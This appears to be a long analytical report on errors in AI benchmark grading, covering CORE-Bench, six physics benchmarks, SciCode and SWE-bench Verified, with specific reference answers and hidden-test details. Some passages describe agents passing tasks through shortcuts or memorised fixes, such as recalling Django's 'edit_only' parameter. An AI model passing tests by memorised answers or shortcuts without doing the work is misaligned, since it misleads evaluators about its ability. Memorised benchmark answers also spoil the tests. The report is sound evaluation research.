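The grading errors came partly from the rule for numbers. Some programs give slightly different results each time, for example because they start from random values. Siegel and colleagues therefore ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95 percent prediction interval around the three results. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, define this as the range of results to expect from a replication due to chance. Nadgir and colleagues print the code for the calculation, which amounts to

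x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, x̄ is their mean and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and widens the range when there are few runs. With three runs t is 4.30, so the range extends 4.97 standard deviations to each side of the mean. Some invented results show how it behaves:

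| Results of three manual runs | Standard deviation | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.770 to 0.870 |
| 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.303 to 1.297 |
| 0.8214, 0.8214, 0.8214 | 0 | 0.8214 only |

When the runs are identical, the standard deviation is zero and so is the width of the range. If the stored 0.8214 came from a figure and the agent found 0.82143 in a log file, the grader rejects the answer, although the two differ only in rounding. Even a difference in the sixteenth decimal place leads to rejection. On most computers, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on the order of the additions.

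Kapoor explains that the team had meant the intervals to cover rounding as well as noise. The intervals could not cover rounding because the formula only measures how much results vary between runs, and a program that rounds its output rounds it the same way every time. This affected most of the benchmark's numerical questions, since only 17 of its 181 questions had answers that varied.

The rule can also be too generous. In the table's middle row, any accuracy above about 30 percent would pass. Siegel and colleagues limited this risk by leaving out papers with very unstable results, such as one whose code gave a probability of 0.42 in one run and 0.78 in the next. But three runs don't always reveal instability. One question asked which line in a plot was highest at a certain point, and all three runs gave the same answer. When several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, Nadgir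 and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer could change.

Their new grading script accepts answers that fall very slightly outside the range. It also accepts an unrounded answer when the reference answer is rounded. Accepting a rounded answer when the reference is unrounded needed a separate fix. In one task, Opus 4.6 calculated an AUC of 0.4929241 but submitted 0.493, the rounded value in the plot's legend. The plot's title gave the unrounded number, so the script now accepts both for that question.

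### Faults in the questions and the data

Other correct answers failed because the question had more than one reasonable reading. One question asked for the colour of the line with the highest activation, but two plots showed that quantity in different colours. Another asked for a p-value when the output contained three that fitted the description. These are benchmark errors, and accepting a wider numerical range would not have fixed them. One reference answer was wrong because it gave the lowest value on an axis when the question asked for the highest.

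Agents also reached valid answers in ways the developers had not foreseen. Kapoor reports that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code often used a correct technique that differed slightly from the expected one, and the automatic grader marked the result wrong. The later audit by Nadgir and colleagues shows how a different method can change a number. One paper's code set the random seed at the top of the script, so an agent that reran only the relevant calculation skipped that line and got different random samples. In another task, the answer depended on whether the agent used a recent version of Python or the older one from the original study.

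The task that the team removed in December 2025 required a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. Agents could no longer complete the task, so changing the grader would not have fixed it.

These faults were hard to see earlier because, as Nadgir and colleagues point out, weaker agents seldom got far enough to produce a correct answer that the grader could reject. The best agent in the original study passed 21 percent of the hardest tasks, and many runs got stuck while installing software. False rejections are also harder to notice in general when scores are low, because real failures outnumber them. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading worked for roughly the first 80 percent of the benchmark, but that people need to check the last unsolved tasks by hand. The case supports him, since eight of the ten or so remaining failures turned out to be correct answers.

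### Counts that do not quite add up

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard page, gives 77.78 percent before the manual check and 95.5 percent after it. The first score is 35 passes out of 45 tasks. The second fits 42 passes out of 44, which agrees with the announcement that one task had been removed and two still failed.

If the eight regraded tasks and the removed task had all been failures, only one of the ten failures would remain, and the score would be 43 out of 44, or 97.7 percent, rather than 95 percent. The counts do give 95 percent if one of the eight regraded tasks had already passed, or if the removed task had originally passed, perhaps because the agent found the answer without the missing dataset.

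The fuller list of fixes from Nadgir and colleagues does not resolve the discrepancy, because it sorts faults by type and covers more tasks than the December review. It includes 15 faulty tasks: seven with grading errors, three with errors in the question wording, one with an error in the reference answer, and four that agents could not solve. The discrepancy is one task, or about two points, so it hardly affects the comparison between the harness and the grader.

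### Comparing the corrected score with others

The leaderboard shows a manually corrected score, 95.5 percent, for only one of its 49 entries. Comparing it with the 62.2 percent for Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code means comparing two grading methods as well as two models. If Sonnet had failed all eight regraded tasks only because of the grader, its corrected score would be about 82 percent. For now, the fair comparison is 78 percent against 62 percent, both under the original rules.

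One run of CORE-Bench Hard also yields only 45 transcripts, a small sample for finding flaws. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculate that people need to read at least 75 transcripts without finding a flaw before they can rule out a flaw rate of 5 percent or more, assuming a reader notices 80 percent of flaws.

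The corrections announced in December covered only rejected answers and a task that no agent could do, but a review also has to check accepted answers. Nadgir and colleagues checked them and found 20 tasks in which an agent could get the right answer without reproducing the study. In one, it could count rows in a data file that came with the code. In another, it could guess a blue line's label from the order in which a common plotting program assigns colours. Passing such a task is weak evidence of the ability CORE-Bench is meant to measure, so the original grading could overstate an agent's ability as well as understate it.

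Repairing the benchmark makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones, as Kapoor acknowledges. CORE-Bench v1.1 dropped 16 of the original 45 tasks, edited 15 and added 10. Opus 4.5's 90 percent on v1.1 therefore can't be compared directly with its earlier 95 percent, and neither score belongs on the same trend line as the 21 percent from 2024. Researchers could download the leaderboard's run logs and apply the new grading rules to old answers, but they would have to leave out the dropped tasks, and only 14 of the original tasks needed no edits.

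## Six physics benchmarks re-graded by experts

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a team of physicists, most of them at Yale University, checked by hand the answers to hundreds of questions from six benchmarks. CORE-Bench's developers had only a few disputed answers to check this way. Leading models had scored poorly on several of the six benchmarks, yet physicists who used the models at work reported strong results, and the team wanted to know which impression was right.

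Three of the benchmarks draw on existing exercises and exams. UGPhysics covers undergraduate physics, PHYBench goes up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics contains advanced problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory (the physics of solids and liquids), and CritPt contains research-level challenges. Every question should have one definite final answer, which a model may write in any equivalent form.

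For HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, reviewers looked only at questions where the original grader had rejected every attempt by one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. This was the case for 250 of 502 questions. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two. Physics PhD students then read each question, its reference answer, one of the model's responses and a preliminary review written by an AI. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered, covering 56 of CritPt's 70 challenges and all 50 CMT-Benchmark questions.

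Each case received one label: model error, grader error or benchmark error. If the question or the reference answer was flawed, the case counted as a benchmark error, even if the model's answer was also wrong.

| Benchmark | Original grading | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rules | 13 | 40 | 3 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 26 | 48 | 0 | 74 |
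| UGPhysics | Rules and an LLM judge | 18 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| HLE-Physics | LLM judge | 86 | 4 | 8 | 98 |
| CritPt | Private grading server | 21 | unknown | 5 | 26 |
| CMT-Benchmark | No public grader | 30 | unknown | 2 | 32 |
| All six | | 194 | 95 | 19 | 308 |

The totals combine two kinds of count. Outsiders did not have the original grader's verdicts on individual CritPt and CMT-Benchmark questions, so those rows leave out grader errors and may include flawed questions on which the model was marked correct. The other four rows count only answers that were marked wrong. Of those 250 cases, 57 percent were benchmark errors, 38 percent were grader errors and 5 percent were model errors.

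Grader errors caused 88 of the 130 failures on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which were graded by fixed rules, but only 7 of the 120 on the two benchmarks with an LLM judge. These counts also give a rough ceiling on the scores each grader allows. On PRISM-Physics, the grader accepted 26 responses and wrongly rejected 48. If all 26 were correct, it rejected 65 percent of correct answers, so a perfect system that wrote its answers the same way would score about 35 percent. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 52 percent for PHYBench, even with five attempts per question, and 96 percent for both HLE-Physics and UGPhysics. Nobody reviewed the accepted responses, so the rate of false acceptances is unknown.

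The labels involved a good deal of judgement. Two students labelled 196 of the 250 cases and agreed on 71 percent of them. A third review settled the other 56. In 34 of those, the choice was between a grader error and a benchmark error, so the model was not at fault either way. The other 22 involved a possible model error. Even if all 22 were counted as model errors, such errors would make up at most 34 of the 250 failures, or 14 percent.

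Reviewing only questions that were failed on all five attempts also hides some model errors. A model that answers a question correctly half the time has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so with a reliable grader its mistakes on that question would rarely reach a reviewer. Grader errors reach reviewers more often, because a grader that always rejects a certain form of answer does so on all five attempts. The share of model errors on HLE-Physics and PHYBench therefore describes persistent failures, and the share among all failed attempts is probably higher.

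### How a correct formula scored zero

One PHYBench question describes three identical balls that touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top, and each ball has weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer is (√6/18)P. The grader gave the model's answer 0 out of 100, even though the two expressions are equal. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives √6P/18.

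Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, designed this grader to give partial credit. It applies edit distance to formulas instead of strings. The program turns each formula into a tree, with an operation at every branching point and numbers or variables at the ends. It then counts the fewest nodes it would have to insert, delete or change to turn the reference tree into the tree of the response. Dividing this count by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives a relative distance r, which determines the score:

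- 100 if r = 0
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if r is larger

This method does give zero when applied to the two formulas exactly as written. The tree for (√6/18) × P has six nodes: a multiplication, a division, a root, 6, 18 and P. Turning it into the tree for P ÷ (3 × √6) also takes six edits. Two swap the operations, two replace the 18 after the root with a 3 before it, and two move P from the end to the front. The relative distance is therefore 6/6 = 1, well above the cut-off. The trees represent how a formula is written, so equal formulas can have very different trees.

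Qiu and colleagues knew this, so their program first simplifies both formulas with SymPy, an algebra package, and checks whether they are equivalent. This should have turned the two tensions into the same tree and earned full marks, so the zero probably came from an earlier step. The program has to find the answer in a LaTeX box, clean it up and convert it into SymPy's notation, and it gives a zero if any of this fails. Ansari and colleagues report the score but not which step failed. If the conversion failed, the remedy would be a better parser rather than a better distance formula. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a condensed matter physics benchmark, extends the method with a parser that also reads intervals, equations and matrices.

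The grader also gives partial credit. If a response gets one coefficient wrong in a formula with 20 nodes, r is 0.05 and the score is 55. A physicist may well want to reward such a near miss, but it is odd that a wrong formula gets 55 points when the correct rope tension gets none. The method also treats all nodes alike, so a slip in arithmetic can get the same score as a change that gives the formula the wrong units. These partial scores don't affect the table above, because Ansari and colleagues counted only a score of 100 as a pass.

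The grading rules on PRISM-Physics failed on even smaller differences. In a problem about a diver slowing down under water, the model's answer agreed with the reference in all four parts. It scored zero because it had "x(t)" where the reference had "x", and the time t beside a fraction instead of inside it.

LLM judges make such mistakes too, though less often here. A question on HLE-Physics asked for the force between the ends of a stretched polymer when the stretch is small. The model gave a general formula, then the correct simple one for small stretches, with a minus sign to show attraction. The judge rejected the answer, apparently because the reference answer had neither the general formula nor the minus sign.

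False rejections also changed how the models compared. On PHYBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5 percent and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5 percent before the correction. Afterwards both scored about 90 percent, so the 20-point gap had reflected how the models wrote their formulas more than how well they solved the physics problems.

### Questions without a single answer

CritPt's challenge 44 is ambiguous in a way that a better parser cannot fix. It concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical model of magnetic spins on a honeycomb grid, and asks among other things for the lowest energy to three decimal places. The question sets three coupling constants to 1 without saying whether they multiply products of Pauli matrices (σ) or of spin operators (S), which are half as large. Physicists use both conventions. Each term in the energy contains a product of two of these, so the second convention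 gives an energy one-quarter the size of the first.

Both results follow from defensible readings of the question, but a grader that stores only one number will mark one of them wrong. The expert fixed the question by writing out the energy formula with Pauli matrices, which leaves only one correct value. According to Epoch AI, experts had spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each CritPt challenge, yet the audit found flaws in 21 of the 56 it covered.

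Other benchmark errors lay in the reference answer. A question on HLE-Physics asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. A cosine never exceeds 1, so the ratio cannot be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. Its writer did the algebra correctly until the last step, which should give 2 − √2. On PRISM-Physics, one multiple-choice question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without giving the distance or the speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the information was insufficient and lost the point.

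Developers who look for such flaws in other benchmarks can still miss them in their own. Qiu and colleagues examined 36 physics questions from an older benchmark, OlympiadBench, and judged 14 of them questionable. They put the questions for their own benchmark, PHYBench, through several rounds of review and a trial with 81 students. PHYBench publishes answers for 100 questions. The later audit examined only the 56 of these that the model failed, and still found 13 flawed.

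### What the corrected scores depend on

After the review, Ansari and colleagues removed the flawed questions from four of the benchmarks and repaired most of those in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark. They then reran the models and graded everything with an LLM judge. The first five columns of the table give their results as average accuracy over four attempts (five for the original CritPt scores). The last column is a stress test, calculated from their figures on the assumption that GPT-5.6-Sol fails every question missing from the corrected set.

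| Benchmark | Questions | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Sol, missing questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 39.5 → 87.6% | 46.5 → 89.9% | 26.5 → 90.2% | 78.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 7.5 → 84.8% | 11.3 → 87.8% | 13.0 → 94.6% | 70.0% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 78.3 → 87.8% | 86.5 → 90.9% | 83.0 → 92.1% | 75.5% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.0 → 75.7% | 41.0 → 64.9% | 47.3 → 78.7% | 45.2% |
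| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 53.5 → 85.2% | 50.5 → 78.1% | 61.0 → 87.2% | 85.5% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 28.6 → 78.2% | 17.7 → 54.6% | 32.3 → 87.5% | 67.5% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the gain remains in the stress test, so that part comes from better grading. CMT-Benchmark shows the effect of repairing questions most clearly. The researchers kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same judge before and after the repairs, so the 26-point gain comes almost entirely from changes to the questions and reference answers.

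HLE-Physics is different because the score rose only through the removal of questions. GPT-5.6-Sol went from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after 86 questions were dropped from the total. If those questions were counted as failures, it would score 45.2 percent, slightly below where it started. The corrected score therefore depends on the judgement that all 86 were flawed. In 13 cases, one student had blamed the benchmark and the other the model. If all 13 were restored as failures, the corrected score would be about 71 percent.

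Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, also reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, checking all 2,500 questions with outside experts, answers from several models and a final internal review. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Model scores rose by roughly 7 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or reference answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14 to 52 percent on the changed questions. Its stated confidence also matched its results much better, because fewer correct answers were marked wrong.

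This supports the view that the exam contained many errors, though the support is weaker for physics than for other subjects. Among the physics questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues rated only 30 percent of the problem statements as valid, and they could not decide on most of the rest. The reviewers at Yale decided against the benchmark in 86 of 98 cases. They may have been able to decide more often because they had the right specialists, since they matched questions to reviewers by subfield. Still, the 78.7 percent deserves less confidence than the scores on PHYBench.

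The choice of questions also biases the comparison between models in GPT-5.6-Sol's favor on the four benchmarks where flawed questions were removed. A flawed question was removed only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed it, so flawed questions that only its rivals failed stayed in. GPT-5.6-Sol was level with Claude Fable 5 on HLE-Physics before the audit and three points ahead afterwards, and the selection alone might explain that lead.

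### Three changes at once on CritPt

CritPt shows the largest gain of the expert-written benchmarks, but the cause of that gain is the hardest to determine because the two scores came from different setups. The original 32.3 percent comes from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, a public leaderboard that runs all 70 problems without an agent harness and sends the answers to the developers' grading server. In the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex harness with tools. An LLM judge compared its answers with reference answers that the reviewers derived themselves because the official ones are secret.

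With this set-up, the model scored 82.59 percent on the 56 reviewed challenges before anyone had repaired a question. Even if it had failed all 14 unreviewed challenges, its score on the full set would have been 66 percent, twice the original figure. So neither the choice of challenges nor the repairs can explain the gap. After the experts repaired 19 challenges and dropped two, the score rose to 87.5 percent. The repairs added between about 2 and 6 points, depending on how the model had done on the two dropped challenges.

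Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, citing the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. They may be right, but the tools changed at the same time as the judge and the reference answers, and could also explain part of the gap. On CORE-Bench, a new harness alone added 36 points to one model's score. The grading server's false-rejection rate therefore can't be calculated from these figures.

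The new reference answers could also be wrong. Each CritPt question had a single reviewer, who could use AI tools as long as they verified the result. If a tool made the same mistake as the model under test and the reviewer missed it, the wrong answer would become the reference and the model would get the point. Reviewers were asked to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, which reduced this risk but could not remove it.

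Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 offers some independent support. It describes a separate correction of CritPt in which experts rewrote 31 problem statements. The model scored 88.4 percent on that version, averaged over 16 attempts. The top score Artificial Analysis lists for the original version is 35.7 percent, from the newer Claude Fable 5.2. But Anthropic also gave its model tools and used an LLM judge, so its result has the same three possible causes. CritPt's developers have since released a revised version, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now uses the 40 hardest questions from it. Running one model with the same tools on the original and corrected versions, and having people check the rejected answers, would show how much of the gap was due to the original questions and grading.

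### A comparison on the same problems

SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, offers a better-controlled test. It asks models to write code for research problems, mostly in physics and mathematics, and grades the code by comparing its output with stored results. Each problem has several steps, and a model solves it only if every step passes. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 65 test problems, whether or not models had failed them, and found 263 defects. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer and corrected the other 64.

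By their count, 192 of the defects could cause a correct program to fail, and these affected 58 of the 64 problems. In the largest group, as in the Kitaev question, the stored result depended on a convention that the task never stated. For example, one problem asks for a standard way of splitting a matrix into two factors, Q and R. An optional last step flips some signs in both factors without changing their product, so the results with and without it are both valid, but the test accepted only one. In other cases the tolerance was too tight, or the program had to draw random numbers in the same order as the reference code. About four in five of the 192 defects took specialist knowledge to spot, so ordinary proofreading would have missed them.

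Hu and colleagues then ran twelve models on the old and new versions of the same 64 problems, in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 58.2 to 98.3 percent on steps and from 23.4 to 92.2 percent on whole problems. Every model gained at least 29 points on steps and 53 on whole problems, where grading errors compound as they did on CORE-Bench. Because the new version dropped no hard questions, this is much stronger evidence of a low ceiling than the HLE-Physics result.

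The corrections could still have made the tasks easier, because a sentence that settles a convention also gives the model information. For four of the models, Hu and colleagues traced each of the 164 newly passed steps to a documented correction. This rules out luck as the main cause, but the added information may still have helped. They also looked for tests that were too lenient and tightened eight. The change in ranking is less certain. Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems, but it had originally led by only one problem in a single run.

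### Mistakes that remained after correction

Even after correction, the physics scores reflect some real errors. On the 116 retained questions of HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol answered 91 percent correctly at least once in four attempts, but only 79 percent of its attempts were right. It can evidently solve many questions that it doesn't solve reliably. Ansari and colleagues also examined 45 questions, across all six benchmarks, that the model answered correctly at most once in four attempts.

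In some of these cases, the model answered a similar question instead of the one asked. One HLE-Physics problem was to add the symmetry factors of three diagrams, which are numbers used in quantum field theory calculations. In all four attempts, the model correctly found 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then reported the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. In a PHYBench question about light from a sodium lamp, the model used a wavelength despite instructions to leave it out.

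In other cases the model overlooked a situation that the question allowed. A CMT-Benchmark question allows the rate at which electrons hop between sites to be zero. The electrons then cannot move, so the material cannot be a superconductor, but in all four attempts the model accepted the statement that it was one. The model also used sound principles where they did not apply. For a projectile that explodes in flight, it reasoned from the centre of mass of the fragments' landing points, although the fragments can land at different times.

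Three leading models made a similar mistake on SciCode. One task specifies an unusual form of an equation, and the models used the textbook version instead. They got it right when an expert's background notes repeated the equation just before the coding step. These notes are optional in the benchmark. Without them, GPT-5.5's score on whole problems in the corrected version fell from 90.6 to 65.6 percent.

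High scores on corrected questions do not carry over to research either. Ansari and colleagues applied agents based on GPT models to several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents did not fully solve any of them, although agents of the same kind had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. One plausible reason is that a corrected benchmark question states every assumption needed for a unique answer, whereas a physicist working on an open problem has to decide which assumptions to make.

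## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: hidden tests that reject working code

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark that grades AI coding agents by running unit tests on their code. The tests should pass any correct program, but many depend on details that the task never mentions, so a working program can fail because one of its functions has an unexpected name.

The tasks come from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. For each task, a user had reported a bug or requested a feature in a post called an issue, and a developer had resolved it with a code change called a pull request, which included new tests. The benchmark gives a model the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The model writes its own change, called a patch, and the grader runs two groups of tests on the result. Tests in the first group failed before the original fix and passed after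 it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second group, called regression tests, passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the patch broke anything else. The patch must pass every test in both groups, and the model sees none of them.

Hiding the tests is sensible, since a model that could read them might write code that passes them and does little else. But *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, argues that a benchmark may hide its test cases but should not hide its requirements. If the public task asks for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, a hidden test can use any valid JSON file. A hidden test that uses a YAML file adds a requirement missing from the public task.

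The first version of SWE-bench had many hidden requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reports that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The user's report doesn't mention a warning, but the hidden test requires the library to warn that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the developers had agreed on while discussing the pull request.

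To remove tasks whose hidden tests reject working code, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people rating each one. They flagged 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of its three raters saw a serious problem, and chose 500 of the remaining tasks for a new version called SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new version. Easier tasks explain at most part of the rise, because scores also went up among tasks of similar difficulty.

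### A function name and two missing issues

Some hidden requirements remained after the screening. One task involves Pylint, a Python code checker that includes a program for drawing diagrams of code. The task is to make this program read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original developer's fix included a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests begin by importing it, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch has no function with that name in the expected file, the import fails and none of the tests in the test file run.

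The grader is therefore matching text. It looks for a stored string in the model's code, so a function called `read_annotation` that did the same job would fail. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) tested the effect of withholding a single hidden name from the reference solution in SWE-Milestone, another benchmark that takes its tests from real projects. The tests failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

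A test can also reject working code because of how it stores a value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, in which a login form has lost its limit on the length of usernames. The hidden test requires the limit to be the integer 255. Many patches failed because they stored it as the string "255", as Django itself does elsewhere, although both produce the same web page.

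Another task, from the algebra package SymPy, has hidden tests for fixes that the task doesn't request. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for whole numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The task quotes only one issue, which reports that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this, but it also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

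OpenAI called tests like Pylint's "narrow" because they accept only some correct solutions, and tests like SymPy's "wide" because they check for functions the task did not request. The Pylint failure is best described as a grader error, since the issue is clear and the reference solution works. The SymPy failure is a benchmark error, since the prompt omits the other two issues and no change to the grading would add them. Deleting the tests for those issues would fix this, as would adding the issues to the prompt, though adding them would make the task harder.

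### The ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI uses coding scores to help decide whether a model is safe to release, so it needed to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

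| Main fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material fault | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to this sample, which OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing the tasks. If 59.4 percent of all 500 tasks had tests that nobody could pass, the ceiling would be 41 percent, about half of what the best models scored. o3 evidently solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so any narrow tests among them at least accept the solutions a model usually writes.

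The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. If correct patches always failed on these tasks and always passed on the rest, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9 percent. The faulty tasks could then account for 16.4 of the 19.1 missing points, so the best score does not necessarily mean that AI could not yet handle a fifth of ordinary programming tasks.

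But OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and the calculation treats them all as impossible. Let f be the share of faulty tasks, r the share of those that a model passes, and g the share of sound tasks that it passes. Its score is

m = (1 − f)g + fr

The ceiling of 1 − f holds only if r is zero, and Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that it is well above that. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and hidden tests for every task and asked whether the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. They flagged a task only if both models' answers were yes. On tasks with known labels, this method flagged 65 of 67 that OpenAI's reviewers had discarded in 2024 for unfair tests and only 4 of 94 that appeared to be fine.

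The two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23.4 percent. If none of those tasks could be solved, the highest possible score would be 76.6 percent, but the two leading entries on the public leaderboard scored 79.2 percent. The top 30 entries solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because among tasks that a developer should finish within 15 minutes, the entries still solved only 41 percent of the flagged ones, compared with 93 percent of the rest.

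An agent can pass a flagged task honestly if it happens to make the same choice as the original developer. The four apparently sound tasks that the judges flagged have tests that require specific details the issue leaves open, such as an exact error message or the order of a list. Nearly all of the top 30 entries passed them, so many agents evidently make the choices the tests expect. A name like `get_annotation` is harder to arrive at by chance, though a model that has seen enough similar code could guess it.

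### Rerunning the failed patches

A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks, changing only requirements that the issue left open. They kept a loosened test only if it still failed on the unrepaired code and accepted both the reference solution and the patches that had passed before. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed the tests for the issue but passed every regression test, and 61 percent passed the loosened tests.

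In one of these tasks, users ask for Pylint to stop storing its data in a folder in their home directory. The issue names a standard location, but the hidden test accepts only a different folder, meant for temporary files. None of the top 30 entries passed the original test, but all 30 passed a loosened version.

Loosening a test lets more patches pass even if the original test was fair, so Aggarwal and Hu ran a control on tasks that neither judge had flagged. They forced the model to loosen one requirement in each task, and 29 percent of the failed patches then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches that the researchers inspected had missed a case related to the reported bug, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Some of the 61 percent are probably wrong in the same way. For example, the loosened Pylint test would also accept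 a folder that the issue gives no reason to use.

Crediting every patch that passed would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each of the top 30 entries and change the rank of 28 of them. One entry's score would rise from 78.8 to 87.8 percent, moving it from third place to first. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound. One model served as a judge and also edited the tests, so its mistakes could have affected both steps.

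The tests also let some wrong patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to the same benchmark and found that they rejected about 20 percent of the previously passing patches from the top 30 entries. At that rate, the leading entry would lose about 79 of its 396 passes, while looser tests would add at most 41, so on these rough figures its score was too high. But new tests can also be too strict, like the defective ones that Gupta and Joshi report.

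### Passing by remembering the original fix

A model can also pass a narrow test if it remembers the original fix. The projects in SWE-bench are public, along with their pull requests and release notes, so a model may have read the solution during training, which researchers call contamination. Contamination can raise the score on any task, but it matters most for faulty ones, because the model can remember the detail that the issue leaves out.

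OpenAI first noticed this in its own model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from Django, has a test that requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django might have added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and it decided to implement it.

The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. A score above the expected ceiling of 83.6 percent should therefore raise suspicion, but a score below it doesn't rule out memorization. A model that solved 74 percent of the tasks and passed another 6 percent from memory would still score only 80 percent.

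It is debatable whether the Django case should count as cheating. An experienced Django developer might also know about `edit_only`, and it would be proper to use that knowledge at work. But the test distorts comparisons between models, because it favors a model trained on the release notes over one that lacks that information, even if both can program equally well.

To see how far contamination extended, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models from different companies on what they could reproduce from the benchmark. GPT-5 had the reference solutions and up to 15 turns per task to draw out details, and a second model checked that it had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the bug report and the lines of code that fixed the bug. OpenAI published examples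 but not the number of affected tasks, so the experiment shows that all three models were contaminated but not how much this raised their scores.

Anthropic found less reason for concern. In April 2026 it reported a score of 93.9 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, about ten points above the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. If all 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty are faulty, the model passed at least 50 of them. According to *Section 6*, a summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's report on the model, the model's results on SWE-bench held up however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks that showed signs of memorisation. Anthropic had a Claude model check each patch for copied code and distinctive comments and estimate how likely it was that the solution came from memory.

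This is good evidence that the improvement over earlier models did not come from remembering long passages of code, but weaker evidence that memory did not help with narrow tests. A model needs to remember only one name to pass the `edit_only` test, and a patch with one familiar name may not look copied. The high score could also mean that many of the 82 tasks were more solvable than the engineers had thought. Telling these explanations apart would require the model's results on each of the faulty tasks.

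### The replacement and its audit

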